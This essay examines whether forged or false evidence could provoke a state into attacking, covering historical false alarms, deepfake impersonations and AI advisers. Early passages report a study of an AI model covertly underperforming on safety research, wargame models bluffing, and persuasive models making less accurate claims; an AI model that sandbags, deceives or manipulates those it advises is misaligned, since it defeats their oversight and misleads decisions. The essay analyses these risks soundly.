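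The paper's most dramatic example is weaker evidence of deception than it looks. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of one game, then announced a limited nuclear campaign and chose that option. The game's rule for random accidents turned that choice into all-out nuclear war.

In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike. It still forecast only a threat, but the opponent struck. An AI adviser that isn't deceiving anyone could therefore still miss an attack after false alarms, much as human analysts have.

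The obvious objection is that the game invites bluffing. Payne had the models enter their announcement and their action separately, and the two did not have to match. A model that bluffs a rival for the state it leads is doing its job and has not deceived its own side. Defenders of the view can reply that the games test ability rather than loyalty. The models kept track of what opponents believed about them and sometimes used their reputation to gain an advantage. An adviser would need the same skills to deceive its users. That reply is fair, but it leaves open whether a model would use those skills against the people it works for.

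In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. In the paper's matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was labeled safety research and about 16% when it was labeled capabilities research. The model kept something from its own users, though doing poor work in secret is very different from planning to mislead a president.

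### How far AI persuades people

To mislead a leader, an AI adviser would also have to be convincing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covered 707 political issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models. Each model argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message did. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. They were also less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

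The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experts included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. People also gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity when AI, rather than canvassers from a fundraising firm, tried to persuade them.

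AI seems to have won mainly by producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

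In experiments from 2025, giving AI models information about the person they were trying to persuade added less than half a point to their effect on average, and no method of doing so added more than one. This counts against the idea that knowing a leader's beliefs would give an adviser great power. But the models received only an opinion score, a short explanation and at most nine personal details, far less than an adviser could learn from years of a leader's papers. They also had to argue for positions the researchers assigned, so the experiments did not test the method Giskes and MI5 used, which was to choose stories that their targets were ready to believe.

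### Would it work on a government?

Persuading a briefed official that an attack is coming is different from persuading the public about policy, because officials have staff who argue back and reports from other sources. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Even the more knowledgeable participants had nothing comparable to an intelligence service. But an official who cannot interpret a radar track may depend on a summary more than any participant depended on a chatbot.

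The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is longer than a president might have in a missile alert, so the results apply better to slow crises. Among participants the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an adviser in daily use could keep renewing the effect, and a false belief could lead to an attack even if it lasted only until the leader gave the order.

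None of this evidence shows an AI system deliberately manipulating a government's leaders. Payne's models played against each other, and the people in the persuasion experiments were members of the public. Defenders of the view can answer that a well-deceived government would not know, just as SOE trusted its Dutch network until two prisoners escaped and told their story. But if a lack of evidence could be a sign of successful deception, the view needs a test that it could fail. Governments could compare an adviser's summaries with the reports behind them. If they did this often and found no sign of deception, the view would become less plausible.

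An AI adviser that someone has corrupted or secretly controls is a more plausible danger than one with aims of its own. It requires only that intelligence services compromise software as they have long compromised agents and radios. An adviser with its own aims would need both a reason to mislead its users about a war and the skill to do it, and so far there is much stronger evidence for the skill than for the reason.

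### Where the four views part

People disagree about whether false evidence can make a state attack. Those who think deception usually works should expect such an attack in a tense enough crisis. Those who stress how hard it is to control the target's response doubt it, because the deceiver would have to provoke a drastic act and predict which one. Those who stress self-deception would check whether the leader already expected war, and those who fear AI advisers would ask which AI system had summarised the evidence.

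The two views also differ on where forgeries should turn up. If easy forgery is the main danger, false pictures and voices should be getting into the channels that leaders trust. Under the control view, most should stay in public, where they are easier to contradict.

The last two views depend most on whether staff check a machine's output, because flattering and deceptive tools both mislead only if people accept what they produce. Each view also favours a different defence: detecting forgeries, keeping several independent channels, protecting officials who disagree with the leader, or making sure that no single AI system stands between the leader and the evidence.

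## Can false evidence make a state attack?

Most of the wartime deceptions described so far aimed to make the target wait or defend the wrong place. A false warning of attack has to make a government act, which is usually harder. Suppose five people in a warning chain can each stop a warning, and a false story has a 70% chance of convincing each of them, independently of the others. A deceiver who wants the state to ignore a real attack has a 99.8% chance of success, because convincing any one of the five is enough, while one who wants the state to attack must convince all five and has a 17% chance. Real chains differ from this example because colleagues influence one another and an American president can order a nuclear strike alone.

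Fear of an imminent attack seldom leads governments to start wars. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined wars between states since 1816 and found only three in which that fear was the main reason for striking first: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which a false report helped to bring about.

### Ems, Sinai and the Gulf of Tonkin

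In July 1870 France objected to a plan to put Prince Leopold, a relative of the Prussian king, on the Spanish throne. On 12 July Leopold's father withdrew Leopold's candidacy. The French foreign minister, the Duc de Gramont, then wanted King Wilhelm to promise never to support the candidacy again, and the French ambassador put this demand to him in the spa town of Ems. The king politely refused, and later sent an aide to say that he had nothing to add.

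Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, received a telegram describing these events and shortened it for the newspapers. He cut the explanations without inventing anything, and the king then seemed to have snubbed the ambassador. The text reached Paris on 14 July. France decided to mobilise that day and declared war on the 19th.

The French ministers also had their ambassador's reports, which described a courteous king. But Gramont had threatened Prussia with war on 6 July, a week before the telegram, and the war minister had told his colleagues that the army was ready. Napoleon III was ill and hesitant, and on the 14th he was still considering an international congress instead of war. Bismarck's version made it much harder to back down in front of an angry public. It gave the French no reason to think that Prussia was about to attack, so it was not a false warning. Bismarck wanted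 France to start the war and predicted its reaction correctly, unlike Dudley Clarke, who misjudged how the Italians would react in Operation Camilla.

On 13 May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel had massed ten or more brigades near the Syrian border and was about to attack. President Gamal Abdel Nasser began sending troops into Sinai the next day. His chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, flew to Damascus to check the report, looked at aerial photographs and found no sign of the brigades. The deployment continued anyway. Nasser told the UN peacekeepers to leave, and on 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June.

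Nasser had reasons to act whether or not the brigades existed. He had a defence pact with Syria, which had lost six fighters to Israel in an air battle in April. Rival Arab governments also accused him of hiding behind the peacekeepers. Fawzi later doubted that the reported brigades were the main reason for the deployment. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet officials were lying or passing on bad intelligence.

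The false report helped prompt Egypt to move troops to the border, but it did not make Egypt attack. Israel attacked those troops, whose deployment was real. A deceiver might therefore cause a war without persuading the deceived state to attack, if that state's precautions look to the other side like preparations for an attack.

False evidence led directly to American air strikes on North Vietnam in August 1964, but no enemy had planted it. North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack, which almost certainly never happened. Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, soon cabled that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered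 the air strikes the same day, and on 7 August Congress authorised him to use force.

The National Security Agency had intercepted the North Vietnamese messages. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the agency, later found that its staff had misread some of them and left out most of those that contradicted the claim of a second attack. He thought they were covering up an honest mistake rather than trying to start a war. Johnson had chosen not to retaliate for the first attack and was running for election against Barry Goldwater, who accused him of weakness. Johnson's officials had already drafted a resolution for Congress and listed targets to bomb.

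The invasion of Iraq is the closest of these cases to an attack caused by a lie. Curveball's false claims about laboratories helped to justify it, but some members of the administration had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein long before they heard those claims.

In all four cases the government had hours or days to think, and someone had presented evidence against the story or raised doubts about it. The false evidence mattered most in winning over hesitant colleagues, legislators or the public. This fits the view that leaders mostly mislead themselves, and gives less support to the idea that a forger could make an unwilling government attack.

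### Four false missile alarms

A missile alarm gives leaders much less time. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as saying the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

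The false alarm of 9 November 1979 was the closest thing to a well-made forgery. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the test data imitated the large Soviet attack American officers had trained for, and appeared at all the main command posts. Defence secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memorandum to President Carter, attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The displays showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none. Officers who received data directly from the sensors noticed contradictions within a minute, and the staff dismissed the attack in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

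In that time at least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Wright says bomber crews went to their aircraft.

The National Security Archive quotes a more alarming account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had heard it from Brzezinski. Odom reported about 250 missiles in his first call and 2,200 in his second. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and wanted confirmation that its bombers were taking off. He then learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. If the story is accurate, the warning reached the White House before the doubts did, although officers elsewhere had noticed the contradictions almost at once.

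The faulty chip of 1980 produced less convincing false evidence of an attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, describes how the chip first caused trouble on 28 May, when for six seconds one command post's display showed 2,020 missiles and another's showed 9,000. On 3 June a display at the Pentagon showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed. NORAD's own screens remained clear because their data came by another route. Staff ended the conference 32 minutes after the first false display. Engineers then installed a software check, but the same fault recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

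Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five missile launches from the United States. Radar alone would have given Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes to decide how to respond, and the new satellites might extend that to 30. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana.

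Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the satellite centre that night, reported that the alarm was false. The crew had found no fault in the equipment but could not see any launches in the satellite's pictures. Petrov doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) notes that the system's designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment, so contradicting the computer took courage.

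But Petrov probably did not save the world single-handedly. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) argues that senior officers would have recognised the alarm as false anyway. Soviet plans also called for waiting until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. At most, the leaders would have issued a preliminary command, which makes it technically possible to send a launch order but is not itself one. This is less reassuring about the United States, whose plans include an option to launch before enemy missiles land. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has also mentioned launching on "reliable data" about an attack, though Podvig doubts that the underlying procedures have changed.

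On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had probably not reached the radar crew. A Russian general quoted by the Nuclear Museum said that civilian rockets and nuclear missiles look practically the same early in flight.

President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders. Podvig doubts this and cites evidence that someone demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Russia Matters collected accounts that range from the Russians seeing "within minutes" that the rocket was harmless to a nuclear war almost starting.

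| Alarm | Time available | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Test software, November 1979 | Three to seven minutes for a presidential decision | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | About 30 minutes for land-based missiles, less for those from submarines | The sensors had detected nothing and the numbers made no sense |
| Soviet satellite, September 1983 | Up to 30 minutes | No launch was visible, five missiles seemed too few, and Petrov distrusted the system |
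| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Probably less than 15 minutes | The rocket was heading towards the North Pole, not Moscow |

Podvig describes other Soviet mistakes that did not lead to an attack. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme that simulated a Chinese missile attack, to impress a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In the mid-1970s about thirty missile command centres received a mistaken order to go on alert, and only one obeyed.

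These were all honest errors, and a forger would try to avoid the clues that exposed them. A forged attack would not involve five missiles, or 220 that had already landed. But in 1979 the attack shown on the displays looked realistic, and the officers still rejected it because the satellite and radar data did not match it. To fool them, a forger would have to corrupt both sets of data, or get the false evidence to someone who could see neither.

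The officers also judged whether an attack made political sense, and Agahi thinks AI systems may lack the context to do this. Wright points out that tensions were fairly low when the 1979 alarm came but rose sharply within weeks, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

An alarm can also frighten the other side. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own. An official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Such an exchange of alerts would be a much faster version of what happened in May 1967.

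### RYaN and Able Archer

In 1981 KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told his officers that their main objective was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). The resulting programme, RYaN, took its name from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad looked for signs such as lights on late in government offices and unusual drives to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. The reports made Moscow more worried.

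RYaN also used a computer model. A 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes its database of about 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and compared the Soviet Union with it. The KGB considered 60 a safe score, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

The model was built on the assumption that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead, so it treated Soviet weakness as a sign of danger. It could not detect an attack. Officials who already feared one might still have taken the falling score as independent evidence, although the score depended on the same assumption about American intentions as their fear.

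In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. The Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. People have disagreed ever since about how dangerous this was. The US National Security Agency, as quoted by the National Security Archive, described it as the most dangerous Soviet-American confrontation since the Cuban missile crisis. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, but according to the 1990 review, the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without realising it.

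Documents released since then show that some senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike under cover of the Able Archer exercise. Sceptics such as the historian Simon Miles reply that Warsaw Pact spies had good information about Able Archer and that Soviet leaders knew it was an exercise. These claims are partly compatible, because Soviet leaders could have feared a war that year without believing that this exercise was the start of one. The evidence for the general fear is much stronger than the evidence for fear of the exercise itself.

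RYaN is a useful test of what leaders do when they already expect an attack. Soviet leaders had spent two years asking for signs of one and then watched NATO rehearse it, but they only raised the readiness of some forces. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising the American alert level in response. Raising it would have given the Soviet officers watching for signs of an attack a real sign to report.

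### An illustration with Bayes' rule

The danger of a false alarm depends heavily on what people believed before it. Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much evidence should change a probability. For an alarm, it can take this form:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

The figures here are invented. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. An alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. The chance of an attack at a given moment might be 1 in 100,000 in calm times and 1 in 20 in a severe crisis.

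| Chance before | Evidence | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One alarm | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | One alarm | 84% |
| 1 in 20 | One alarm, but a second, independent sensor detects nothing | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | Two reports from one forged source, counted as independent | 99.8% |
| 1 in 20 | One alarm, with a 20% chance that someone would forge it | 20% |

In calm times, an attack is still unlikely after the same alarm, which helps explain why officers could dismiss so many alarms. In a crisis, the alarm means an attack is likely. If a second sensor of the same quality detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 99, back to what they were before the alarm.

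Counting one source twice is especially dangerous. Suppose a leader thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be ten times as bad as failing to fire before a real attack lands. The leader should then fire only if the chance of an attack is above 91%. One alarm in a crisis puts that chance at 84%, which is too low to justify firing. But if the same false report arrives by two routes and the leader treats it as two independent warnings, the chance will seem to be above 91%.

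The last row shows the effect of fearing forgery. If there is no attack, an alarm can now come from a forger (20%) or from an ordinary error in the remaining cases (1% of 80%), so the total chance of a false alarm is 20.8% rather than 1%. One alarm then raises the chance of an attack only from 5% to 20%. This doubt protects a leader from being fooled, but it weakens a true warning just as much. A second sensor that the forger cannot reach would largely solve the problem, because alarms from both sensors would raise the chance of an attack to 96%.

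Nobody knows the real probabilities, and officials estimate them poorly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were far too confident and especially prone to false positives (judging false things to be true). Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. If officials show the same tendency in a crisis, they might start by overestimating the chance of attack, which would make a single false alarm more harmful.

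### Alarms that nobody survived to study

Every missile alarm that historians can study ended harmlessly, but if one had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no historians left to study it. The harmless outcomes alone are therefore not enough to conclude that missile alarms are safe.

How far the alarms got can still provide evidence. Suppose that over several decades an average of four false alarms would reach the final decision to launch, and that each had a 50% chance of causing a war. The records of countries that survived would contain, on average, about two alarms that reached that decision and were rejected, and would contain none only about one time in seven. No alarm in the count by Hart and Goldwater led to a conference that included the president, and Podvig describes no false alarm that led to a preliminary command. That suggests few alarms came close to a launch.

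This reply is weaker if leaders nearly always launch once an alarm brings them to the final decision. If nine in ten such alarms caused a war, survivors would find no rejected alarms about two-thirds of the time. The records are also incomplete. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012, and Podvig calls the Soviet evidence fragmentary.

Conventional wars provide a better check, because many people survive to record how they began. If false warnings often made states attack, historians should have found many wars that began this way. Reiter's three cases suggest that such wars are rare. But a conventional army usually takes days to mobilise, and its leaders seldom fear losing most of their forces within half an hour.

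The conditions that kept past crises under control may also change. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that the great powers avoided direct war in Cold War proxy conflicts by managing a high risk, sometimes only just. Leaders had hours to decide and ways to communicate, but the paper argues that AI is likely to shorten decisions and make communication less trustworthy. Chance also mattered in past crises. The American scholar Scott Sagan has pointed out that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. A forger could choose to send a false warning when leaders were already expecting an attack.

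## Can AI-made forgeries reach the sources that leaders trust?

Since 2022, AI-made fakes have reached senators, ministers and at least one president. The publicly known ones arrived through social media and news reports, or through calls and messages from people pretending to be officials. There is no public record of one arriving through spy satellites or intercepted communications, or of a government moving its forces because of one.

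Forgeries can reach some sources much more easily than others. Anyone can post a fake video, and a caller needs a phone number and a pretext to reach a minister. To get a false image into a classified system, someone would have to break into the system or set up a physical decoy for its sensors to record.

### Social media and news

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers used a Ukrainian television channel's website to post a video in which President Zelensky seemed to tell his troops to lay down their arms. The government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear. Viewers noticed that the head in the fake did not fit the body, and Zelensky answered with a video of his own the same day. No unit is recorded as having surrendered because of the fake.

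Forgers were still using the same idea in August 2026, when pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated AI-made videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), which summarises research by NewsGuard, reports that the videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks. They were propaganda rather than forged orders, since Ukrainian commanders do not take instructions from lawmakers on Telegram.

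Fakes that circulate in public do sometimes reach more trusted sources. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Bellingcat, an investigative group that uses public sources, traced the footage to an older press conference and concluded that his words had been faked with AI. By then the video had nearly 700,000 views and several Indian news outlets had reported it as real.

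A fake Daily Telegraph front page calling Pakistan's air force the king of the skies began circulating on 10 May, the day of the ceasefire. Within about a week, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, had quoted it in the Senate. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn exposed the mistake, according to the Deccan Herald, and Geo News confirmed it by looking up the real front page (*Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*). Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* adds that the forger may have used AI. The page flattered Dar's own side and the fighting had already stopped, so believing it caused Pakistan only some embarrassment.

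In December 2025 an African president believed a fake, AI-made news broadcast about a military coup in France. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso had posted the video, which got more than 12 million views, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025). President Macron said that the worried president had contacted him about it. According to heise online's *Fake news about coup*, the message came five days after the video appeared and asked Macron what was going on. Facebook did not block the video, and the teenager eventually removed it himself, according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French ‘coup’*. The president was able to check the story with Macron, who was certain to know whether it was true. He had time to do so, and nothing in the video threatened his own country.

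The clearest case of officials acting on a fake image followed a small earthquake in north-west England that same month, when a picture that was probably AI-made showed serious damage to a bridge in Lancaster. 1News (2025) reports that Network Rail, the public body that runs the tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. In an answer to parliament, published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), a transport minister said that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report. Stopping trains does little harm and is easy to reverse, so it made sense to act before knowing whether the picture was real. An army can also reverse an alert, but an enemy may respond before it does, as Israel did to Egypt's deployment in 1967.

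Synthetic images also circulated during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* describes them as part of a wider effort by America's opponents. Willis (2026) reports in *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* that President Trump posted an AI-made video in November of American troops kneeling in prayer on a runway. Fact-checkers had identified the video as fake in April, but it was still circulating. The post does not show that Trump was fooled, because politicians also share videos they know to be artificial. Neither article links a synthetic image to a military decision.

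Even a crude fake can draw a nuclear threat. In December 2016 a website invented a story in which Israel's defence minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry then said publicly that the story was false, and nothing came of the exchange. A telephone call or a quick search would have discredited the story, which even named the wrong man as Israel's defence minister.

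### Calls and messages from apparent counterparts

In September 2024, someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba emailed Senator Ben Cardin, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and arranged a video call. Kuleba was by then Ukraine's former foreign minister (Stars and Stripes, 2024), having left office earlier that month, but the call still went ahead.

The caller looked and sounded like Kuleba on video, and he asked Cardin sensitive questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department, which told him it was a deepfake, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official* (2024), Cardin said that he hung up after it became clear "immediately" that the caller was an impostor. But Senate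 security officials told staff that the attempt stood out for its sophistication and believability. Punchbowl News' *Special Edition*, which broke the story, says that the FBI was investigating. The caller's face and voice seem to have been convincing, and it was his questions that gave him away, so a more patient forger might have kept the conversation going much longer.

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account in Secretary of State Marco Rubio's name on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left AI-generated voicemails for at least two of the five, according to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. Fortune (2025) reports that the cable warned all embassies and consulates on 3 July, so the impostor may have had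 more than two weeks before the warning. Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that the messages fooled anyone, and an American official told the Associated Press that the attempts failed.

Someone impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, seems to have had more success that spring. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that senators, governors and business executives had received messages and calls from the impersonator, some in a voice like hers. Some recipients grew suspicious only when the caller asked questions about Trump that Wiles would have known the answers to.

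Impostors could reach leaders through trusted channels before they had AI. In September 2023 two Russian comedians telephoned the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, with one posing as the head of the African Union Commission. She spoke frankly about how tired European governments were of the war in Ukraine. The public found out about six weeks later because the comedians wanted an audience and released the recording, but an intelligence service would have kept it secret.

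These cases show that an impostor can reach senior people and sometimes hold their attention. All of the impostors seem to have wanted to get information or money, or to embarrass their targets. None is known to have tried to convince a leader that an attack was under way, so these cases provide little evidence of how a leader would react to such a call.

### How well people and software recognise fakes

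Listeners can no longer rely on how a voice sounds to tell whether it is real. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) asked people whether recordings were human or AI. The listeners judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the cloned ones to be human, so a judgment of "human" raised the odds that a voice was real by only about 7% (62 ÷ 58 ≈ 1.07). In another 2025 study, Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that people thought a clone and a recording of the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. The listeners did not know the speakers, and a minister who talks to Rubio every week might do better.

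People are no better at spotting AI-generated faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary participants spotted 31% of them, which is worse than guessing. People with an exceptional memory for faces spotted 41%. Five minutes of training raised these figures to 51% and 64%. The training taught people to look for visible flaws, which newer image generators produce less often.

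Detection software does well on the collections of fakes its designers used and much worse on new ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors' scores for telling real from fake were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but worse than human forensic specialists. Published figures for satellite images are scarcer, and many come from testing software on fakes made by the same methods as those it was trained on.

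Even a good forgery detector would be of limited use to a busy staff. Suppose it catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine items, and that one item in a hundred is fake. Among 10,000 items, it would flag 90 fakes and 990 genuine ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. It would miss the other ten fakes, which the staff might then trust more because they had passed the check.

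### Satellite images and reports built on public sources

*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a Swiss defence report, describes two military uses of images, as sensor output and as a means of persuasion. AI mostly helps with persuasion, where a picture only has to look right. A forged reconnaissance image also has to be consistent with every other image of the same place.

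After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers on the move that day. Bellingcat compared them with commercial satellite images in 2015 and found false dates and signs of editing. AI could have hidden the editing, but the commercial images would still have contradicted the ministry's.

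People have posted fake satellite images online in several recent wars. To deceive a government that buys its images from a satellite company, a forger would have to alter the company's data before delivery. Security researchers have long discussed this possibility, but no confirmed case seems to be public.

Intelligence reports built on public sources are easier to contaminate, because analysts draw on news, social media posts and documents that forgers can already reach. According to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, researchers at China's Academy of Military Science warned in 2023 that rivals could use AI to fake technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. Researchers at a Chinese police university wrote in 2024 of "false information pollution". Recorded Future thinks Chinese counter-intelligence could use such forgeries against Western analysts. These are predictions, and the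 report documents no actual case.

A Chinese defence institute has applied for a patent on a military language model trained on both public sources and reports from spies, intercepts and satellites. If anyone builds it, a forgery planted on a public website could influence answers that appear to draw on secret intelligence.

The best evidence that a forgery can get into intelligence reports is more than twenty years old. In October 2001, Italian intelligence told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. The claim came from forged documents, but American analysts worked from summaries and a transcription for a year before the United States obtained copies. In March 2003, two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the documents were fake. Its staff had quickly found errors, partly through internet searches. One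 letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier.

The forged Niger documents were crude, but that hardly mattered while nobody was looking at the originals. Meier describes how a false story also gains credibility by moving between outlets. In 1983 the Soviet Union planted a story in an Indian newspaper that the US Army had created AIDS. Newspapers in other countries repeated it, two East German biologists supplied supposed proof in 1986, and an American television network mentioned it in 1987. By then it was hard to tell where the story had started. AI could correct the kind of mistake that exposed the Niger documents, and it could write the repeated versions of a story in an afternoon.

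### What it takes to fool a sensor in Ukraine

In Ukraine both armies have fooled military sensors many times, mostly with real objects and real signals. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) draws partly on visits to Ukraine and interviews with officers there. It reports that a decoy no longer works on its own. The decoy also needs a heat source, occasional radio transmissions and tracks on the ground, because the enemy has several ways of checking it, as in Jones's lemma. A Ukrainian tank brigade commander told Ryan and Singer that what worked a year earlier no longer does.

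Deception in the air is cheaper. Russia's air attacks include unarmed drones built to look like armed ones on radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites reports that decoys have made up half of some waves. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. The Ukrainians know that many of the drones are decoys but still have to deal with them. The decoys waste ammunition and attention, but they don't make anyone believe in an attack that isn't happening.

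Maurin also describes making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in January 2025. The Ukrainians did not know whether their own men or Russians held a certain trench, so Maurin pretended over the radio to be inside it and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out to check, which meant that the Russians held the trench. The Russians trusted the channel because they thought they were eavesdropping on it, and the drone let the Ukrainians see the response immediately. The trick required no AI. Maurin, who has since founded a company that makes decoys, also proposes aiming deception at the software that sorts targets, but says its effect there is untested.

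Larger deceptions have needed more preparation. Before invading Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, Ukraine gathered its assault force in neighbouring Sumy, where the Russians could see it. Like Egypt in 1973, it gave a false reason for the troops' presence, claiming they were there to defend Sumy. Ukraine also encouraged the belief, common in Russia and among its own allies, that it was too weak for a large offensive.

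Ukraine had not managed to surprise Russia in this way the year before. Russia learned the structure of the attacking force from leaked documents from Ukraine's partners and the timing from public statements, and it had broken into Ukrainian communications. Ryan and Singer quote an account that says Russian commanders often understood the plan better than Ukrainian units did. Forged videos would have done little to help Ukraine, because Russia had better sources.

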